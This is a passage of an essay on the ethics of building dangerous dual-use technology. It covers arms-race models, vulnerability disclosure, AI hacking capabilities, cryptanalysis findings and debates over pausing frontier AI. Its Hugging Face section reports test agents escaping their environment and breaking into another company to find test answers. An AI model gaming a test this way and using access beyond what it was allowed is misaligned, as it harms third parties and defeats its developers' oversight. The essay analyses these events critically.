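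2. Each team chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety.
3. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*. The team with the highest score builds the technology first.
4. The winner succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.
5. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*. The number *e* is the enmity between teams. If it is 0, they don't care who succeeds, and if it is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

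When *µ* is large, skill mostly decides who wins. When it is small, a team can gain a lot by cutting corners.

Suppose that no team knows any team's capability, including its own. All *n* teams then choose the same safety level, *s*, and each has a 1/*n* chance of winning. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*. Winning instead of a rival is worth *s* × *e* to it on average, so it gains *εse*/*µ*. But it also loses *ε*/*n*, because it is more likely to cause a disaster in the cases where it would have won anyway. In equilibrium, the gain equals the loss, so *s* = *µ*/(*en*). The risk of disaster is therefore 1 − *µ*/(*en*), or zero if *µ* is at least *en*.

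For example, if *µ* and *e* are both 1, two teams will each choose a safety level of one half, so the risk of disaster is 50 percent. If a third team joins, the safety level falls to one third and the risk rises to 67 percent. If instead two teams remain but their enmity falls to 0.5, they take full precautions and the risk is zero. Real risks probably won't match these numbers, but they illustrate why Armstrong and colleagues recommend building trust and merging teams.

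More surprisingly, information can make the race more dangerous. In the two-team example with full enmity, the risk rises from 50 to 67 percent, whether each team knows only its own capability or both teams know everyone's. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to gamble on cutting precautions, and a leader that knows a rival is close has a reason to cut them to stay ahead. The apparent conflict with Regan and Davidovic's advice to share information is limited, because most of what they want states to share is about how they test and limit their weapons, which needn't reveal who is ahead. Armstrong and colleagues also admit that secrecy can undermine trust.

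Adding more teams doesn't always increase the risk. If teams know only their own capabilities and skill matters a great deal, only the weak teams take chances, and a weak team is less likely to win when it has more competitors.

Suppose a third team that always takes full precautions joins the race in the two-team example, while the original teams keep their safety level at 0.5. The newcomer's precautions slow it down, so it wins only about 4 percent of the time, and the risk of disaster falls only from 50 to about 48 percent. If its arrival led the other two teams to lower their safety level from 0.5 to 0.48, that benefit would disappear.

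These results depend on the model's assumptions that precautions always slow a team down and that a careful team can help only by winning. In reality, a careful team might develop safety methods that its rivals adopt, or show regulators what to require. Someone who enters a race for these reasons needs evidence that rivals will adopt the methods or that regulators will act.

### When replacement justifies building

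The replaceability argument depends on how likely someone else is to build the capability, how much worse their version would be, and how much one's own entry speeds everyone up. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a laboratory's weapon would cause 100 expected deaths, a replacement would cause 150, and building first would prevent the replacement. Building then does less harm only if the chance of replacement is more than two thirds. If building also adds 20 expected deaths by spurring on other developers, the chance must be more than 80 percent. If it adds more than 50, building does more harm even when replacement is certain.

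The chance of replacement is easiest to judge when there is one vacancy and a known candidate, as in George's case. It is much harder to judge with a foreign government. The fear of a German bomb was reasonable in 1939, but by 1942 Germany had decided against an industrial effort to build one. Even if someone else would eventually build a weapon, refusing does some good if it delays the weapon by two years, because people would have that time to prepare defences or negotiate a ban.

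Builders should judge how much worse a replacement would be by comparing themselves with whoever would probably come next, not with the worst developer they can imagine. They are badly placed to make this comparison, since most people think they are more careful than their rivals. Outsiders who could inspect both developers would be better judges, but military secrecy usually prevents such inspections.

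Builders may also overlook how much they speed up others. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave the Soviet Union details of the plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet bomb, tested in 1949, was a close copy. Historians often estimate that spying saved the Soviets a year or two. Better security might have stopped Fuchs, but the United States could not use the bomb without revealing that it worked. Within weeks of Hiroshima, Stalin ordered an all-out effort to build one.

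## Building AI systems that can attack in order to protect against attack

Someone who steals a program for breaking into computers can use it the same day, whereas the Soviet Union took about four years to build an atomic bomb even with the plans that Klaus Fuchs supplied. Defenders write such programs anyway, because trying to break into a system is one of the best ways to find what needs repairing.

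People who find a flaw in software can report it to the maker, keep it to themselves, or write an exploit, which is a program that uses the flaw to break in. Finding the flaw takes the same skill whatever they do next. An AI model that is good at finding flaws would therefore be as useful to a gang that wants to blackmail a hospital as to the hospital's security staff.

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) point out in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* that publishing research can also help both attackers and defenders. They think disclosing software flaws often favours defenders, because the maker can fix the program, but that nobody should assume the same about AI research.

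### EternalBlue and the decision to disclose

The US National Security Agency (NSA) spies on foreign communications and also helps protect American ones. For years it used EternalBlue, an exploit for a flaw in Microsoft Windows, without telling Microsoft about the flaw. This helped the agency gather intelligence, but it left everyone who used Windows, including Americans, exposed to anyone else who discovered the flaw.

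In early 2017 the NSA learned that it had lost control of its hacking tool EternalBlue and warned Microsoft, which released a fix in March. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the tool in April. In May, attackers used it to spread WannaCry, a program that locked people's files and demanded payment to unlock them. WannaCry infected more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. It disrupted at least 80 of the 236 National Health Service trusts in England, which had to cancel thousands of appointments. The American and British governments later blamed North Korea.

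An intelligence agency can reasonably say that spying on hostile governments protects its citizens. But the English patients gained little from the NSA's use of the flaw, and nobody had asked whether they would accept the risk. The repair had also been available for two months when WannaCry struck. Even when a defender reports a flaw and the maker repairs it, people can still suffer if they don't install the new version.

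The American government has a formal procedure for deciding whether to disclose software flaws, called the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, and published its rules in November 2017. Officials from several departments consider how widely people use the software, how much harm an attacker could do, how likely others are to find the flaw, and how useful it is for intelligence or police work. The rules favour disclosure in most cases, and each year officials must reconsider any flaw they have kept secret. However, the NSA provides the secretariat, the deliberations are mostly secret, and agreements with contractors or foreign governments can keep some flaws out of the process.

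Whether an agency should keep a flaw secret depends heavily on how likely others are to find it. In 2017 Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation studied more than 200 secret flaws and estimated that outsiders discover and disclose about 5.7 percent of such flaws in a year. At that rate, a flaw kept for five years has about a one-in-four chance of becoming public. If thousands of people can run similar AI models on the same software, they will probably find many of the same flaws much sooner. An agency then gains less by keeping a flaw secret, and the case for finding and repairing it first is stronger.

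### When defenders gain more

An AI model that can attack helps defenders if they get it well before attackers have anything as good, if they can repair flaws quickly, and if nobody else gets hold of it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that defenders have a six-month head start and that their model finds 1,000 serious flaws, all of which attackers would find with an equally good model. If defenders can repair 100 flaws a month, 400 will remain when the attackers catch up. If they can repair 200 a month, they will finish with a month to spare. But if attackers steal the model after two months, they will have 800 unrepaired flaws to use at the slower repair rate and 600 at the faster.

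A head start or a faster model therefore doesn't help defenders much if they can't repair the flaws they find. Repairing a flaw can also reveal it, because attackers can compare the old version of a program with the new one to see what changed. People who are slow to update may then be in more danger than before.

### Giving defenders the model first

In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic gave about 50 organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, early access to its model Claude Mythos Preview. The company was unwilling to release the model generally because of its hacking skill. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* says the aim was to give defenders of critical software a head start. By June the participants had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), and the company was adding about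 150 more organisations.

That is a large benefit if the participants repaired most of the flaws, and if attackers would otherwise have found them. The number of flaws found doesn't establish either condition. Repair can be especially slow for open-source programs, which volunteers often maintain in their spare time. Anthropic offered $4 million in donations to organisations that look after such programs, alongside $100 million in credits for using the model.

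The same report on the launch, *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, notes that Anthropic did not train the model on security tasks. Its hacking skill came from general training in coding, reasoning and acting autonomously. A company therefore can't avoid creating this danger just by deciding not to build a hacking tool. It would have to limit its models' general abilities or find a reliable way to remove their hacking skill.

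This also limits what Project Glasswing can justify. Once a company has a model that can carry out attacks, letting defenders use it first is clearly better than releasing it to everyone at once. But this resembles the duty to guard a weapon one has already built, and it doesn't show that anyone should have built the model. Defenders need a head start partly because AI companies keep making attackers more capable.

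In August 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and more than 100 other companies warned that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks, as Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reports. In their open letter, they called this period the "defenders' window", according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026). Some of the signatories influence how long this period lasts, because they choose when to release their next models.

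Days later, OpenAI announced that its Astra model had reached the company's "critical" threshold for hacking ability. OpenAI planned to release the model broadly but to let only trusted testers use its strongest hacking abilities at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

Developers limit access to particular people because they often can't judge a request by its content. A security engineer and a criminal may both ask a model to explain how an exploit works. Refusing would deny the engineer useful help, but answering might help the criminal's next attack succeed. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) proposes checking the user instead. In its example, a mechanism outside the model detects when the model is drawing on specialised knowledge of viruses and stops the answer unless the user has permission to receive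 it.

Such checks have drawbacks too. Someone must decide whom to trust, and large companies will usually qualify more easily than small hospitals or volunteer programmers. A criminal might also steal a trusted user's password. And the checks apply only to models that a company runs on its own computers, since anyone can run a downloadable model without asking permission.

### The Hugging Face incident

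In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI runs such tests to learn what its models can do and what safeguards they need before release. To measure their full ability, it turns off some of the safeguards that normally stop them from attacking. It ran these tests in an environment meant to be separate from the internet.

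The models got out because they were looking for the answers to the test. OpenAI (2026) explained that the models realized Hugging Face might have the solutions and broke into its systems to get them. The main model was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. Another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, also took part.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that the intruder gained access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. The company found no evidence of tampering with its public models and datasets. It had to rebuild parts of its systems, replace credentials and call in outside investigators. It also reported the break-in to the police, since it did not yet know that the intruder came from another AI company's test.

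OpenAI had several warnings beforehand, which OpenAI later set out in a technical report:

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents in training runs reach the internet without permission; around this time an internal team notices |
| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to a hacking test, but they advise that it need not stop |
| 5 July | Staff find that agents have taken control of a service in the test environment, and shut it down |
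| 7 July | Hacking tests resume after repairs |
| 8 July | Agents begin to reach the internet through a different flaw |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the break-in |
| 19–20 July | OpenAI notices suspicious activity, connects it to the break-in and tells Hugging Face |

OpenAI acknowledged that some of these early signals could have led it to respond sooner. The decision to resume on 7 July is the hardest to defend. OpenAI had repaired the flaw it knew about, but it also had evidence that its models could find flaws nobody knew about, which was the skill the test measured. The leaders handling incidents did not yet understand how much the agents had been communicating with one another. That may partly excuse them as individuals, but the company should have made sure they knew.

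OpenAI exposed Hugging Face to a serious risk without its consent, in order to learn about OpenAI's own products. This is a better objection than the one to intending wrong, which doesn't apply because nobody at OpenAI intended to harm Hugging Face. Other companies may benefit if the tests lead to better safeguards, but that doesn't excuse avoidable risks. The models needed to install some software during the tests, but OpenAI could perhaps have copied it into the test environment beforehand and cut the connection completely.

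Unlike a virus that leaks from a biological laboratory, these models looked for a way out, because getting out helped them complete their task. Hacking tests therefore become more dangerous as models become more skilled, and a test environment that contained every earlier model may not contain the next one. Developers also need the test results most when models are more skilled.

OpenAI afterwards restricted access to the prototype and tightened its controls, accepting that this would slow its research. It also brought in outside organisations METR and Redwood Research to assess how the models had behaved. These are reasonable steps for a company that has harmed someone by accident, but an outside review in June would have been more useful to Hugging Face.

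The incident also showed how safeguards can obstruct defenders. Hugging Face's staff tried to use leading commercial models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the intruder, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the requests contained real attack commands, so the staff used a downloadable Chinese model, GLM-5.2. Hugging Face advised other companies to have a suitable model of their own ready before an attack, but did not conclude that commercial models should have no safeguards. OpenAI has since added Hugging Face to its programme for trusted users, but a defender who applies for permission only after an attack has begun may get it too late.

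### Finding weaknesses in cryptography

Defenders need a much longer head start on flaws in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps data private, than on most other software flaws. Most software flaws affect one program, which its maker can repair, but a cryptographic flaw can affect much of the internet at once, and replacing a method everywhere can take years.

Public-key encryption, which protects things like online payments and private messages, depends on calculations that are easy to do but seem very hard to reverse. AI Frontiers' *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* explains that nobody has proved they are hard to reverse. A large enough quantum computer could reverse the ones that most systems use today, so governments and companies are moving to "post-quantum" methods, which should resist such computers.

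In July 2026 Anthropic reported that its researchers had used Claude Mythos Preview to find a much better attack on HAWK, a proposed post-quantum method for digital signatures. They also found a new attack on a weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) notes that neither result affected any system in use. Willison (2026) quotes the cryptographer Matthew Green's view that there could not be a better time for AI to become good at codebreaking. It is much easier to reject a weak method while experts are still considering it than to replace it once it is in wide use.

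On 30 November, Anthropic published results on cryptographic methods that people had already started to adopt. An unreleased Claude model had found a new way for a quantum computer to attack some problems based on lattices, which are repeating grids of points in hundreds or thousands of dimensions. Two of the main post-quantum standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, rely on problems of this kind.

The new attack is faster than earlier ones only when the keys, the secret numbers that protect the data, are extremely long. Invented formulas show how this can happen. Suppose the old attack on a key of length *n* takes 2^*n* steps and the new one takes 2^(10 × (log₂ *n*)²). For a key of length 256, the old attack takes 2^256 steps and the new one takes 2^640, which is far slower. For a key of length 4,096, the old attack takes 2^4096 steps and the new one only 2^1440. If nobody uses keys longer than 256,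 the new attack is a mathematical advance but no practical threat. The real attack would take more operations than there are atoms in the observable universe, according to Hindustan Times' *Are AI models putting cryptography at risk?*

Anthropic had shared its drafts with outside cryptographers and the US government before publishing. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of 21 cryptographers, concluded that the attack fell far short of breaking the new standards. It advised everyone to keep moving to them, because a quantum computer could break the old methods far more easily. This advice mattered because people who heard only that AI had weakened post-quantum cryptography might have stayed with the old methods.

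Meanwhile, rumours had spread that AI companies could break the internet's encryption. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography* (2026) quotes Elliot Glazer's complaint that keeping the discovery secret for weeks had caused unnecessary panic. Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, puts more of the blame on people who speculated instead of waiting. Glazer's complaint is easier to make in hindsight, because outside experts had to study the attack before anyone could be confident it was harmless. If it had been dangerous, publishing it immediately could not have been undone.

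### The request for a pause

On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that now protects the internet. They said the weaknesses did not affect the post-quantum standards or pose an immediate threat to the public. The companies had reported the weaknesses to the US government, restricted access to the findings and withheld their methods. Both planned to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by mid-2027, several years earlier than previously planned.

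The New York Times had reported that the NSA asked both companies to suspend their cryptography research. VandeHei (2026) also reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the Trump administration asked AI companies to pause this work. According to VandeHei, the companies had not broken encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power, and one fear among intelligence officials was that China might steal the research.

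It is unclear whether every company agreed. The joint statement did not mention a pause, and the news agency AFP said it appeared to confirm that tests were continuing (Khaleej Times, *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat*, 2026).

The companies' statement cited Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for work on the foundations of cryptography. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) supports giving people time to prepare before publishing a dangerous result. But it argues that slowing research itself would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries, since nobody can assume that mathematics will stay within one country or a few companies. Goldwasser also points out that people trust cryptographic methods because experts have spent decades trying to break them.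 She co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has a commercial interest in the subject, but her argument doesn't depend on it.

Her argument is strongest for the new standards. If they have a serious weakness, defenders need to find it before the whole world has switched to them, because the discovery would change what defenders should do. The argument is weaker for the old methods, which experts already want to replace. Some organisations might replace them sooner after seeing a complete attack, but the companies' warning could have much the same effect without anyone building one.

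A pause can also be useful without stopping adversaries. Suppose a rival would need two years to find a practical attack on the old methods, and most organisations need three years to replace them. Those organisations would be in danger for one year. If an American company developed the attack now and a spy stole it, they would be in danger for almost three. The research might still be worth doing if it were the only way to learn that the old methods were failing, but the companies and the government already knew enough to issue a warning.

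It therefore seems sensible to keep testing the new standards but not to turn known weaknesses in the old ones into working attacks. This may be difficult, because a technique that works against one method can suggest ideas about another. Before they release a model, the companies need to know whether it can help to break widely used cryptography. They could often stop testing once they had good evidence that it could, without completing a working attack.

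Moving to the new standards also can't protect encrypted messages that a spy agency may have recorded years ago in the hope of reading them later, because nobody can change the encryption on the agency's copies. A head start that begins only now doesn't help people whose old messages could endanger them.

### Testing for biological danger with harmless tasks

Developers also want to know whether their models could help someone make a biological weapon. They can't find out by asking people to make one, but they can test whether a model helps with harmless work that requires similar skills.

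*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. One group could use AI models and the internet, and the other could use only the internet. Only four people in the AI group and five in the other group completed the core set of tasks, which is not a significant difference. The AI group did slightly better on four of the five individual tasks, but those differences could have been due to chance.

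The trial is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn most beginners into competent virologists. But so few people finished that it could easily have missed a smaller benefit. It also didn't test trained biologists, who might know better what to ask, or the much stronger models of late 2026. A developer can't rely on it when deciding whether to release a new model. Developers would need to repeat such trials as models improve, but each trial takes months, and companies now release models every few months.

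This kind of test is much easier to justify than the one that harmed Hugging Face, because a participant who succeeded would not have made anything dangerous. Researchers also sometimes train small AI models to behave deceptively or harmfully, to check whether their methods of detecting and correcting such behaviour work.

### Applying the conditions for defensive research

Defensive research on germs is easier to justify when it is necessary, nothing safer would work, the amounts are small, and outsiders know about it and can review it. AI companies can show that the threat is real, since criminals and governments already attack computer systems and will use AI to do it. Searching for flaws in important software is necessary to repair them. It is much less clear that anyone needed to run hacking tests in an environment with a route to the internet.

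A laboratory can make just one gram of anthrax, but a developer can't make a small amount of a model, because anyone who copies the file can run it as often as their computers allow. Developers can reduce the risk in a similar way by limiting who may use the model, how many copies may run at once and what those copies can connect to. But these limits give little protection if a spy steals the file, so a company that can't keep its models from a determined government shouldn't assume that its defenders will have much of a head start.

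The cryptographers who examined the lattice results are a good example of outside review, since they knew the subject and reached their conclusions before most people saw the papers. However, they did not decide whether Anthropic should have done the research. The NSA has more power over such decisions. VandeHei reports that it examines unreleased models more closely than the public knew, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them. But the NSA once kept EternalBlue for its own use, so it is not a neutral judge of which flaws the public should hear about.

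The companies are right not to publish methods for attacking cryptography that people still depend on. They could be more open about facts that seem unlikely to help an attacker, such as how many of the flaws they find have working fixes and whether they agreed to the NSA's request.

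## The argument for building frontier AI more safely than rivals would

Frontier AI means the most capable general AI models at a given time. Some of the people who build it think it could kill everyone, but they build it anyway because they expect less careful people to build it if they stop. Anthropic has defended this reasoning more openly than any other company. In autumn 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published two essays that rely on this reasoning, while critics inside and outside the industry argued that the reasoning was mistaken.

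### The premises

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, recalls wondering early on whether to work in AI at all. He decided that building AI was not like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster, because the danger depends on the choices of the people who build it and the societies that govern it. A careful company could therefore lower the risk from everybody's AI as well as its own. The argument has four premises:

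1. Others will build powerful AI whether or not the careful company does.
2. How dangerous that AI is depends heavily on how its developers build it.
3. A careful company at the front lowers the total risk, even after counting any speed it adds to the race.
4. If taking part lowers the total risk, taking part is permissible, and perhaps required.

The claim that others will build powerful AI is easiest to believe when many developers have similar capabilities. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei says that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. But "others will build it" can mean that they will do so eventually or just as soon. If one or two companies set the pace and the rest mostly follow, a leader that stopped would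 give everyone more time. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, thinks two American companies now dominate the frontier.

The premise would also be false if governments could stop everyone at once. *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, published in Mint, argues that they could. It proposes halting production of chips that can train new frontier models, while allowing chips that can only run approved ones. One Dutch firm, ASML, makes the most advanced machines for printing chips, and it depends on one German firm for mirrors. Anyone who cheated would need hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years, which would be hard to hide. This is decent evidence that a global pause is possible, though not that governments will agree to one.

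The argument assumes that a developer's care makes AI safer. Whether it does depends on the state of alignment research, the effort to make AI systems reliably do what people want. Developers can make today's models harder to misuse, but if nobody knows how to align a system much more capable than people, a careful company's version might be nearly as dangerous as a careless one's.

Amodei's main evidence that a careful company helps is what he calls the Race to the Top. Rivals can adopt the safety methods Anthropic publishes, and they imitate its good practices to compete for staff. When recruits choose Anthropic because of some practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

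Amodei denies that the Race to the Top means hurrying to build safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI. That strategy would require a company to be ahead, whereas leading by example can do some good from behind. Amodei accepts this, although he thinks an example is more powerful when the leading company sets it. Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of public policy, said more bluntly that "You can't do safety from second place", a line that Shapira discussed with a guest in *AI Has Become Profoundly WEIRD, But Is Anyone Noticing?*. If Amodei is right that an example still works from second place, the Race to the Top is a weaker reason for being at the frontier than Heck's line suggests.

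Amodei also admits that being ahead speeds up the whole field. To show that Anthropic has lowered the total risk, someone would have to weigh the practices its rivals copied against the time lost because it sped up competition. Amodei thinks the company's record supports its strategy, but he is not a neutral judge. Outsiders could check whether rivals adopted a practice soon after Anthropic did, and whether they released models earlier because of Anthropic's releases.

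Amodei gives three reasons for not stopping: authoritarian states must not build AI first, AI will bring great benefits, and building it safely is possible. Only the first depends on others building AI. Benefits such as curing diseases would be a reason to build it even if Anthropic had no rivals. Kavka defended nuclear deterrence only as a way to prevent great harm, so someone who accepts his premise need not accept Amodei's argument from benefits.

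Delay can also lead to deaths. Amodei's own father died of a disease a few years before there was a cure. About 60 million people die each year. If AI could prevent a tenth of those deaths, a figure chosen only for illustration, a year's delay would lead to 6 million deaths. Among 8 billion people, adding 0.075 percentage points to the risk of extinction would lead to the same number of deaths on average. A year's delay would then be worth it if it lowered the risk by more than that. People who put the risk of extinction at 10 percent or more can't easily use the benefits of AI as an argument against a year's delay, unless they think the year would barely reduce it.

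### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon, a British researcher, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from very large amounts of data. He accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds human abilities. His posts reached 100 million people, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026).

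Stanciuc (2026) points out in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Coxon did not call the companies' safety work fake. He had moved to Anthropic earlier in the year because of its reputation for safety and found its efforts sincere. But according to Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, he came to believe that no company could responsibly build AI that surpassed people at a wide range of tasks without government intervention or an industry-wide slowdown.

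Coxon also described how his colleagues justified their work, in posts that Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* reproduces at length. He thought that many people at OpenAI had not taken the risks to heart, and that people at Anthropic understood the risks well but believed nobody else would act responsibly, so they had to get there first. He called this an arrogant gamble that should not start from a private company's internal chat, and said that taking it would require extraordinary confidence that no better path existed.

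The researcher who quit Anthropic believed there was a better path. He thought the break-in at Hugging Face had made an agreement among American companies more realistic, and that preventing a global race might require "a temporary ban on improving model capabilities", as Nairametrics' *Anthropic researcher quits, warns AI labs are ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026) reports. He objected partly to treating rivals' behaviour as fixed, and partly to a company making the decision for billions of people who had no say in it, even if it judged the odds correctly.

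Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied the next day that Coxon was right about the danger. He put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10 percent. He said Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to have one.

The 10 percent figure is a personal estimate that nobody can check against experience. Hubinger's account of the missing plan is harder to dismiss, because he runs the work. The argument for taking part could still hold, since a careful company might notice that it has no plan and stop in time. But much of the value of having a careful company at the frontier then depends on whether it would stop.

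### Amodei's two essays

Four days after Coxon resigned, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called on the industry to slow down. He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer because it was increasingly able to help build the next generation of AI. The Hugging Face incident also worried him, because he feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group of AI agents might be able to take over the whole internet.

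He thought a pause had made little sense when people first proposed one in 2023, because researchers could have learned little from the weak models of the time. He compared studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Researchers could learn a great deal from current models, and he believed an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk of disaster.

That claim also strengthens the case against having taken part in the race. If an extra year or two of preparation would now greatly reduce the risk, a company that has brought powerful AI forward by that much has greatly increased it. Amodei could answer that Anthropic sped things up by much less, but his essay doesn't settle how much it did.

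Anthropic's CEO called for the AI industry to slow down. He proposed that companies give outside evaluators the same access as employees, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and that democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to giving evaluators that access. OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, said his company would do the same, and Elon Musk also backed the call to slow down, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

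Altman's commitment is some of the best evidence for the Race to the Top, because OpenAI was following a practice that Anthropic had just adopted. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had said in January, in an interview that Shapira replays in *Special Report*, that he thought he would support a pause if every company and country joined. Support from the heads of so many rival companies makes it harder for any of them to say that the others would never slow down.

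The governments were less willing. According to Alberto, President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins", and China's side called Amodei's proposal a "Cold War playbook". American competition law is another obstacle, because a court could treat an agreement among competitors to slow down as an illegal restriction of output. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* explains that existing exemptions give only partial protection, so companies may need the government's help to make such a deal.

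Others doubted that Amodei should be the one to propose the pace. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that competition makes AI more dangerous, but points out that Anthropic was ahead in the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A company that is ahead gains if everyone slows down. This is a good reason for someone else to set the limits and check that companies keep to them, though it doesn't make Amodei insincere or his proposal wrong.

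In his second essay, published on 30 November, Amodei outlined a law that would require risk assessments, audits and outside evaluators working inside companies. It would also limit how fast AI could improve itself and how fast the frontier could advance. He announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. He called this delay very substantial in such a close race.

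A reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether the delay might be a natural gap between training runs that Anthropic had presented as caution. Outsiders can't tell from the announcement, but the evaluators Anthropic has let in probably could, which is a good reason to have them. Amodei says their role includes checking that the company keeps its safety commitments.

In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026), of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, argues that six weeks, or even a year or two, is far too little time. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so slowing down enough would probably require an international agreement. Lifland and Amodei disagree about how hard alignment is. If Amodei is right that a year or two would remove most of the risk, a modest lead over China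 might be enough.

### "Against SURA"

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog *Astral Codex Ten*, joined the dispute with a post called "Against SURA". SURA stands for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness". Under Alexander's definition, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes, SURA requires companies that take alignment seriously to stop, even if they expect the race to continue without them, and requires their employees to quit, including those who work on alignment. It also requires a country that takes alignment seriously to ban or heavily restrict AI progress, even if it expects other countries to keep going. Alexander adds that SURA has "no plan for what happens if race dynamics continue anyway".

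Alexander does not want a race and supports what he calls Plan A, a global pause or slowdown. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) describes the AI Futures Project's version, which depends on the United States and China regulating AI jointly. Alexander's earlier dialogue on Astral Codex Ten, *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, makes fun of people who hear any proposal for a mutual pause as a call for America to stop alone.

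But he thinks Plan A will probably not happen, and wants to keep a fallback called Plan C. Vitalik Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, summarises it in four steps:

1. Companies that take alignment seriously widen their lead over the others.
2. When AI is about to become dangerously superintelligent, they agree on a pause among themselves.
3. They put all their effort into making one AI safe.
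4. They release it at the last moment before the other companies catch up.

The objection to SURA follows from this. If the careful companies stop and the people who care most about alignment leave the industry, nobody will be able to carry out Plan C. Telling careful people to stop therefore gives up the fallback in the hope of making Plan A more likely, and Alexander doubts that it would. The practical advice is to work for a global pause while keeping careful people where they would be needed if it failed.

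Mowshowitz disagrees with most of Alexander's post, but he accepts that a global pause is the best plan, that it is unlikely, and that much of the hope for a good outcome lies in the fallback. He calls this Alexander's strongest point. It is strong because someone can think the race is terrible and still want the most careful people to be in it.

The argument is weaker on how well the fallback would work. Alexander puts the overall chance of disaster at 25 percent, but thinks a really good version of Plan C would fail at most 10 percent of the time. He reached the lower figure by taking a little less than half of the 25 percent, because a good Plan C would be a much better situation than he expects. This doesn't explain how the companies would solve alignment in the time available. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, found it "extremely wild" to expect them to do it with a lead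 of 6 to 12 months.

### Whether it is wrong even if it works

Mowshowitz starts from the commonsense view that anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone should probably stop. He calls this work "rather deontologically evil", meaning that it breaks a moral constraint, and he fully rejects the excuse that someone else would do it. Alexander compares the researchers who do this work to people who give the companies money by using frontier models. Mowshowitz rejects the comparison because one customer has a tiny effect on the race, while a researcher is deliberately working to make the dangerous thing.

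However, Mowshowitz says he is not a deontologist, and that one might decide to build anyway after weighing the harms and benefits. He objects to pretending that there is nothing wrong with doing so. Good enough results can therefore override his constraint, so he and Alexander are closer than the word "evil" suggests. They still disagree about how strong the evidence must be to override it.

The constraint also needs a basis, and the natural one is that Anthropic exposes everyone to a terrible risk without asking them, since the objection to wrongful intentions doesn't apply to a company that intends no one's death. Amodei's best answer would be that each of those people is safer with Anthropic in the race than without it. If that were true, they would have a reason to accept the risk, unlike the residents of the neutral town, who faced a neighbour's nuclear accident and gained nothing.

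This answer seems right, but it makes the moral premise depend completely on the factual ones. A company that relied on it would owe the public good evidence that its presence lowers the risk. People might agree to accept one danger to avoid a greater one, but the company's own confidence isn't enough to establish which is greater, because its shareholders have a financial interest in the conclusion.

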